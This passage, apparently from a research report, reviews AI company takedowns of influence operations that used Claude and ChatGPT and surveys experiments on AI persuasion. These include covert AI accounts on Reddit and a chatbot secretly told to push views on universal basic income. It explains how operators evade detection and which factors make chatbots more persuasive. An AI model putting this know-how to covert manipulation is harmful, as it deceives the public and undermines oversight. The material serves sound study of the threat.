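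The most widely distributed of the nine operations got its audience from Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017 and that already broadcast daily in the Central African Republic. The operation used Claude to produce programmes more cheaply and to handle some of the station's personnel management, including scoring employees' articles for political content. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach in cases like this one, where state media distributed the material.

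Operators who had to build their own audience did worse. The French network had about 70 websites, a matching X account for each and more than 250 accounts for commenting, or roughly 390 outlets in all. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) used a team of about 400 people to run 470 pages, accounts and groups in the 2016 US campaign. The French network was of similar size, but a single Claude account supplied its articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Its operators designed the articles partly to improve the sites' search rankings. Low readership would matter less to an operator writing for software, which researchers suspect is what the Pravda network of pro-Russian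 sites is doing.

Anthropic's claims about reach should be read with some care. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it reported no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. OpenAI reserves the same category for campaigns with some sign of reaching real audiences. Anthropic's overview also lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its detailed account of the UAE case describes delivery only as the operator's goal and says Anthropic cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience.

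### Front organisations and invented journalists

OpenAI's recent cases suggest that operators have had more success using an institution's credibility than posting from many fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with an index that rated Russia's sovereignty favourably. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the institute. The articles on its website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. Posts typically got few views, though some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. It could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

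A second Russian operation had a similar design and spread much further. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had an invented leader called Mia Clark. Local recruits, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, did much of the research and writing. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But most of their requests seem to have been for help with reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

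During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to announce that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it. OpenAI rated the operation five out of six, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Because the denial is public, this evidence does not depend on OpenAI's private records. The denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but not how many people believed it.

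The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen real outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that is weak evidence of how many people read a given article. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but these got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk. OpenAI rated the operation four, while most of the campaigns it tracks rate one or two. This operation and the Russian one were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact.

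In both operations, people ran the strategy and dealt with outsiders. OpenAI judged that both closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Newspaper editors and local researchers gave the operations access to audiences that the fake commenters could not reach.

Two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 relied more heavily on social media posts and had less success. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of users who generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and another who attacked US tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own activity and put the tariff campaign in Category One. OpenAI is an interested party, since it needs data centres and the tariff campaign's accounts had also spread false claims about a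 leak of ChatGPT users' data. The company benefits from exposing foreign support for the opposition to data centres, but its finding that this support achieved almost nothing is easier to trust because it serves the company's interests less.

### The problem of undetected campaigns

None of these cases is a fully autonomous influence campaign. One possible explanation is that such campaigns are rare because they offer operators too little. The operators Anthropic and OpenAI caught include government institutions, state broadcasters and firms that sell influence. They had access to capable models but kept people in charge of targets, messages and distribution.

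Agents can work largely alone in other kinds of operation. In the same September report, Anthropic describes hackers who left groups of agents to attack several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. Feedback may explain some of the difference. An agent trying to break into a server soon finds out whether it has succeeded, but an agent trying to change opinions in Ostrey can judge its progress only by likes and replies.

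Models may also be worse at this work than at hacking. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary, reports that in Anthropic's tests Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The finished model refused the tasks from the start, so these results presumably describe a version without its safety training. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may not have this limitation.

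The other explanation is that investigators catch only careless operators. Several of the known operators were remarkably careless. The fox8 accounts published ChatGPT's refusals, and the Iranian state employees who hid their location from Anthropic then named their institutions in conversations with Claude. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports about other covert operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI inferred from them a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Most of that effort seems to have taken place where OpenAI could not see it.

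More careful operators can run a downloaded model on their own computers, as Olejnik did, where no AI company can see what they are doing. According to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Linvill, a researcher whose team follows Chinese influence accounts, doubted that China would use OpenAI's chatbot if it seriously wanted to change the debate about data centres. But he also thought that China's AI work in this area had so far been ineffective. Operators whom a company catches may also switch to another provider. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russia-origin operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 and that came back the following year, using other companies' tools to make videos.

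The published cases are also unrepresentative of the campaigns that companies catch, because Anthropic chooses the most notable and novel ones for its reports. The typical detected campaign is probably cruder than those in the table. However, Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings do not measure what they would have achieved otherwise.

Campaigns in which Claude or ChatGPT runs hundreds of accounts around the clock are more likely to be rare than to be going unnoticed, because they would generate a great many requests for the company to notice. Anthropic noticed the service with 100 accounts in 2025, when its models were much weaker. The company reports are almost no evidence of how common such campaigns are on privately run models. GoLaxy claimed to use a model from outside these companies, and the public learned of it through a leak.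 Whatever model it used, a large swarm on a public platform might still be detected from the links between its accounts, as fox8 was. A swarm that worked mainly through private messages would be much harder to find.

Investigators could try to estimate the number of missed campaigns from the overlap between separate searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose Meta found 20 campaigns and OpenAI found 15, and 5 of them were the same. OpenAI would have caught a quarter of Meta's campaigns, and if it caught the same share of all campaigns, there would be about 60 in total. One apparent overlap is "Michael Harrison", an invented journalist in the Iranian operation, who had already surfaced in March 2026 when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). But the calculation assumes that the searches are independent,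 and AI companies give one another tips. Anthropic, for example, found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. Shared tips increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate also can't account for campaigns that neither company is able to see.

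## Hyperpersonalised persuasion and what personal data adds

An operator who compiles profiles like GoLaxy's presumably expects tailored messages to persuade better than a good message sent to everyone. Experiments suggest they do, but only slightly. Personal data has added much less persuasiveness than the best training methods or prompts, and the best-known figure for personalised AI's persuasiveness comes from a comparison between conditions that differed in more than the use of personal data.

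### What personalisation can mean

The operator spreading the rumour about Ostrey's tap water could personalise it most simply by writing one text for young parents and another for pensioners. Everyone in a group, or segment, gets the same text, so the operator only needs to know which group a person belongs to. Political campaigns did this long before language models existed.

With a language model, the operator can cheaply write for a single person instead. The operator could give it a profile of Marta, who is 34, votes Green and has a baby, and get back a message about mixing formula milk with tap water. This is hyperpersonalised persuasion, because the text depends on data about one individual. Microtargeting covers both the message for parents and the one for Marta, since the operator uses recorded traits to choose what to send in both.

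A chatbot can personalise a conversation without having a profile of the user. If Marta mentions that she trusts the council's laboratory, the chatbot can respond by discussing the laboratory. Her remark is probably a better guide to her opinion on water than her age is. But conversations also last longer than leaflets and have room for more facts, so the finding that they persuade better does not prove that knowing about the person helps.

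An assistant that had stored months of conversations with Marta would have all of this, plus a record of how she reacts. That record might show that she distrusts the mayor and often ends up agreeing with her sister. The assistant could try one argument in March and a different one in May, and keep the one that worked. The main experiments on personal data have used answers from a short questionnaire, so they are weak evidence about an assistant like this.

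### Isolating the effect of the data

To measure what Marta's profile adds, researchers need to change only the personal data and keep the model, the topic and the other instructions the same. They randomly assign each participant a message based on their own profile, one written without a profile, or one based on a wrong profile, such as a stranger's.

The difference between correct data and no data shows what an operator gains by having the profile. Researchers include a wrong profile to catch side effects of the prompt. A prompt with a profile in it is longer and usually comes with an instruction to adapt, which might make the model write more warmly or more firmly whoever the reader is. If a message meant for a 70-year-old angler persuades Marta as much as her own does, the details in the profile made no difference. Researchers also need the group without data because a wrong profile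 can put readers off, in which case correct data would beat wrong data even if it did not help.

Personal data can improve the choice of argument only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose the argument about formula milk moves parents by 6 points and pensioners by 2, while an argument about water bills moves parents by 2 and pensioners by 6. If the two groups are equally large, sending everyone the same argument moves them by 4 points on average, and matching the argument to the group moves them by 6. Now suppose the formula argument moves parents by 6 points and pensioners by 4, while the bills argument moves parents by 5 and pensioners by 3. Parents are still easier to persuade, but the formula argument works better on both groups, so knowing who is a parent does not help the operator choose between the arguments.

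### The Levers study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of what personal data adds. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, discussed it with a language model for two to ten turns and then rated it again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They measured a model's effect as the difference, in points, between the final ratings of people it tried to persuade and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

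The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways. First, and most simply, they put the participant's initial rating and written reason for it into the prompt. Second, they trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further items, including age, gender, education, ideology and party. Third, they gave the same items to a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be. The reward model then picked the most promising of 12 or 20 candidate replies.

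Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that was 8.5 points without it, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The sample was large enough to establish that the gain is real, which smaller studies could not do, and that it is small.

| What changed | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
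| The model received personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| The prompt asked for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model picked the replies of open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| A reward model picked the replies of commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaced the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Ten times more computation went into pretraining (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so the 27% is a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points on the scale, achieved with the prompt that asked for facts. The reward model helped most with models that anyone can download. In their tests, it raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator running a small model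 privately could therefore match that version's persuasiveness.

On commercial models, personal data added about as much as the researchers' reward model, which added only 0.6 points. The large gains from post-training came from the reward model on open models and from whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o between August and March.

### Why facts persuaded, and what they cost

The number of factual claims the model made explained much of the difference between persuasive and unpersuasive conversations. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, using everything the researchers knew about a participant added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

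Some prompts based on psychological theories did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which tailors a message to its audience by presenting a position in terms of their own moral values. Another was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Hackenburg and colleagues say these methods may work better for human persuaders, for instance if people find an AI less empathetic.

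The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. Overall, an automated checker rated 81% of claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the prompt asked the newer GPT-4o for facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%, probably because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

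The researchers also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, post-training and use of personal data. The most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Conversations with these systems contained an average of 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation contained 5.6, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

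These effects come from paid participants, who could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average. People outside a survey may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. The comparison of personal data with no data is also limited, because participants' replies soon revealed their views even to a model without a profile. The 0.43 points are what a profile adds to a conversation, and it might add more to a leaflet, which can't adapt to a reader's replies.

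### Where the 81% figure comes from

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the study most often cited for the power of personal data. It found that participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without it. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding personal data.

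In the experiment, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

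GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% compared with the same human opponents, and human opponents with personal data lowered them by 15.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data (1.812) by the ratio without it (1.219) gives 1.49, so personal data raised the odds by about 49%. The 2025 article reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. The *Author Correction* (2026), published on 3 September, gives a P value of 0.07 and a 95% interval of −2.9% to +127.6%, and states that the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

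With only 150 debates per version of GPT-4, the experiment could not distinguish a large benefit from none, so the correction does not show that the data was useless. The experiment's best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the much larger Levers study makes a gain of that size hard to believe.

The 81% advantage over humans is smaller than it sounds, because it refers to odds rather than to the number of people who changed their minds. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%, so in pairs of debates where one opponent was more persuasive than the other, personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. By the same conversion, personalised GPT-4 would be more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the personal data had no effect.

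*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a paper from October, cites this figure as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data" but does not mention that this persuader was human. The paper assumes that personalisation makes messages more persuasive and uses personalised messages in every condition that involves a persuading model, so its experiment cannot test that assumption.

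*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one of its twelve estimates involved personal data, and that one came from the debate study, so the review adds no new evidence on the effect of personal data.

### Single messages with correct and wrong data

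A profile should be more useful to a model that writes a single message than to one that holds a conversation, because the first has no replies to adapt to. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote messages to about 3,700 Americans, half about immigration and half about teachers' political views in the classroom. Each message argued against the reader's position. Some readers got a generic message, while others got one based on a profile that included their religion, income, occupation, home town and party. GPT-4 had instructions not to mention these details openly.

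The messages generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored ones did about as well as the generic ones. The researchers also tested conversations, but the model had the profile in all of them, so only the single messages isolate the effect of the data. They estimate they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from tailoring unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 0.43 points.

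The profile may have mattered so little because GPT-4 changed how it presented its case while keeping largely the same arguments. When the researchers mapped the messages by similarity, the tailored and generic ones formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped almost completely. GPT-4 may have failed to use the data, or the same argument may work best on nearly everyone. The second explanation fits another result. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, depending on their initial views, but within each group no type of message clearly did better.

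*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals based on correct personal data, no data and wrong data. Across two experiments, about 1,300 Americans each read six short posts for cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. People or GPT-4.5 had written the posts, either for a general audience or for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity, so the tailored posts were aimed at segments rather than individuals. For the wrong data, the researchers reversed the reader's profile, so an older, right-wing, religious man would see a post meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

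| Result in the second experiment | Correct group | General audience | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of AI-written posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human-written posts (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

Correctly matched posts raised more money than general ones in this experiment, and wrongly matched posts raised about the same. In the first experiment, by contrast, correct matching raised no extra money and wrong matching reduced donations. The ratings of AI-written posts were more consistent. In both experiments, readers found wrongly matched posts less persuasive than general ones, while correct matching made no significant difference. The gap of 0.38 between correct and wrong matching was due entirely to wrong matching, but it would have looked like a benefit of personalisation if the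 researchers had left out the general posts.

The differences in donations were tiny in absolute terms, since 2.6% of ten cents is about a quarter of a cent. All six posts also competed for the same bonus, so some of the extra money may have come from the other charities. A real campaign would rarely get someone's age, gender, politics and religion all wrong at once, so the measured effect of wrong data is an upper estimate.

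Advertising research has a weaker design. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line phone adverts that GPT-3.5 wrote for people high in openness, who like new ideas, and for people high in neuroticism, who worry easily. Readers high in openness rated the advert meant for them 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. The advert for people high in neuroticism did no better with them than with other readers (3.84 against 4.00). The experiment had no neutral advert and compared different people reading the same text, so the openness result may only show that open-minded people like phone adverts more. The paper's most striking result, that 59.1% of people preferred AI-made adverts to human-made ones, comes from a second experiment that used no personal data.

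### The covert trial on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to compare generic and personalised messages on ChangeMyView, without telling the forum's users. People on this Reddit forum, which Olejnik's simulation also drew on, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts answered some posts with generic replies, based only on the post. For others, a second model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history, and the reply used these guesses. The remaining posts got replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, which fitted the reply to the community instead of the person.

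The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, community-matched replies 9% and human comments about 3%. The gap of about one percentage point between personalised and generic replies is better evidence of what personal data adds than the gap between AI and humans, which most reports concentrated on. Some of the model's guesses about users were probably wrong, which would have reduced any benefit from personalisation.

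None of the users had agreed to take part. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The researchers argued that telling users would have ruined the experiment, and said a team member had checked every comment before it went online. But checking for harmful content does not replace consent, and people had come to the forum to argue with other people. After the moderators made the trial public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

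The trial is hard to weigh as evidence. It tested the right comparison on people who did not know they were in an experiment, which paid surveys cannot do. However, the results come from a draft that was never peer reviewed, and the forum's users had asked to be persuaded, unlike most targets of an influence campaign. There is also an argument for ignoring the results altogether, so that researchers gain no credit from covert experiments. The Levers study also concluded that personal data adds little, using participants who had consented, so the case for that conclusion does not depend on this trial.

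### Whether richer data would change the result

People who think personal data is powerful can reply that these experiments used very little of it. Six facts from a questionnaire are a poor substitute for years of searches, purchases and private messages. Argyle and colleagues accept that some hard-to-obtain background information might make tailoring work better. The models were also old. The newest in the Levers study date from early 2025, and a stronger model might find an argument for Marta that GPT-4o would miss.

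The Levers study provides a partial answer. Its models received participants' own written explanations of why they held their opinions. Few facts seem more useful for changing someone's opinion, and a shopping history certainly looks less useful, yet the gain stayed below 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only a little in which arguments work on them. If that is correct, better data soon stops helping because there is little variation to predict. Richer profiles also contain more guesses, and wrong guesses can make a message less persuasive, as the charity appeals showed.

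Sensor data might still overcome this limit. A profile describes how Marta differs from other people, while a sensor could track how she changes from minute to minute. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that disagreed with them. Each person had four conversations. In two of them, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, once before the researchers told participants about the sensing and once after.

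Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without. The average additional shift with sensing was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). On a 0–100 scale that would be 9.5 points, more than twenty times what personal data added in the Levers study.

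An effect that large from 24 people calls for caution, and the experiment did not test the data on its own. When the chatbot received the measurements, it was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. Without the measurements, it had no such instructions. The researchers did separate the two in a preliminary test. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost all replies when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instruction and in 3% when it had only the measurements.

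That test showed that the combination changed what the chatbot wrote, but not that the chatbot had read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. Participants may just have found a more assertive chatbot more convincing. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate would help test this. If it persuaded just as well, its persuasiveness would not depend on having the participant's own heart rate.

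Long memory is the most plausible way richer data could matter, but none of these experiments tested it. An assistant that has argued with Marta twenty times has evidence about what changes her mind, which neither her age nor her pulse provides. That evidence would give it an advantage only if she differs from other people in a stable way. If facts work best on her too, the assistant will spend months learning what the Levers study found in a few minutes per person. It might also gain her trust over that time, but that would come from the relationship and could happen without the assistant storing much about her.

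Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact than what to tell them. In the Levers study, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because people who already agree have little room to move. An operator who could use profiles to skip those who agree would gain nearly 6 points per conversation, more than ten times the gain from tailoring the message. In 2016, by contrast, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) reached mostly people who were already on its side with its Twitter posts.

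## AI persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

An operator who knows whom to contact still has to get those people to listen. Most experiments skip this step, because the researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot. They measure the effect per conversation, which is how far one conversation moves the person who has it. The effect in a population also depends on how many people have such a conversation:

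effect in a population = share of people exposed × average effect on an exposed person

Suppose a chatbot convinces 10 of every 100 people it talks to that the tap water in Ostrey, a town with 10,000 adults, is contaminated. If 2% of those adults discuss the water with it, it convinces 20 people, or 0.2% of the town's adults. Raising its success rate to 15 in every 100 would add 10 people. Keeping the original rate but reaching 10% of the adults would add 80.

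### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried hard to find people who could shift opinions more per conversation than AI. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts, which had worked best in the Levers study.

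| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

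The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. In every group except the random workers, the best persuader won £1,000. The AI still moved people by about 13 points on average, while the best individual human, a coached debater, moved them by an estimated 9.9. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

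As coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from no improvement.

The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI wait and write messages of about the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The match was imperfect because the slowed AI's conversations had more turns. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 280 for the coached debaters and 1,900 for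 the AI at full speed. The experiment also slowed the humans by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a canvasser with a phone could do.

This result is a problem for anyone planning to use AI covertly. A persona posing as a retired plumber would arouse suspicion if it answered every message with 300 words within a second, so it would have to send shorter, slower replies and lose most of the AI's advantage. It might still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and an operator could run thousands of such personas at once.

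The AI's speed probably mattered because it allowed the AI to make more factual claims. When slowed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Accuracy made little difference, and participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think that the partner had "lied or made things up".

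The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is well established (11.3 to 18.1). Canvassers who are used to working in person may have been at a disadvantage in a text chat.

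Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign that wanted votes would therefore have to hold its conversations shortly before the election or keep repeating them.

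### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Political campaigns buy a lot of advertising but seldom have debating champions, so adverts are a more practical comparison for chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

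Newer models were more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents rose by 20.3 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 points after an advert. Chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advert.

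The second comparison is weaker because the minimum-wage advert appeared as a blank page. The researchers had to estimate its effect from the 2025 study, adjusting for differences between the two samples. Their second experiment, which added Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, had no advert. The direct evidence that chatbots persuade better than adverts therefore covers four models and one issue.

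Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, although the Levers study might suggest that such instructions help every model.

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change than opinions about tuition fees. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

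### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) joined. Participants could use the researchers' chatbot for anything they liked. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, read files and speak, much like a commercial assistant.

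For the first four weeks, everyone had the same ordinary chatbot, to get used to it and perhaps come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

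The researchers chose UBI because views on it should have been easy to influence. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into everyday questions about work and money. Questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so a company may reach a smaller share of ordinary users.

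| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant (95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069). To express the effects in percentage points, Velez and colleagues counted support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. On this measure, the covert effect may be zero (−1.6 to 3.7 points), while the open conversation clearly moved many people (16.9 to 24.9 points). Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers and answered the same questions, so comparing them is much more reliable than comparing separate studies.

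### Why the covert effect was so small

Two in five members of the covert group never saw a mention of UBI. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers' estimate is 0.068, because they counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. By either estimate, covert persuasion shifted exposed people's views less than a fifth as much as the open conversation did.

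Incomplete exposure therefore explains only part of the gap. If a covert mention had worked as well as an open conversation, reaching 60% of the group would have produced an effect of 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. The actual effect was about a sixth of that. The rest of the gap must come from what happened after people saw the message.

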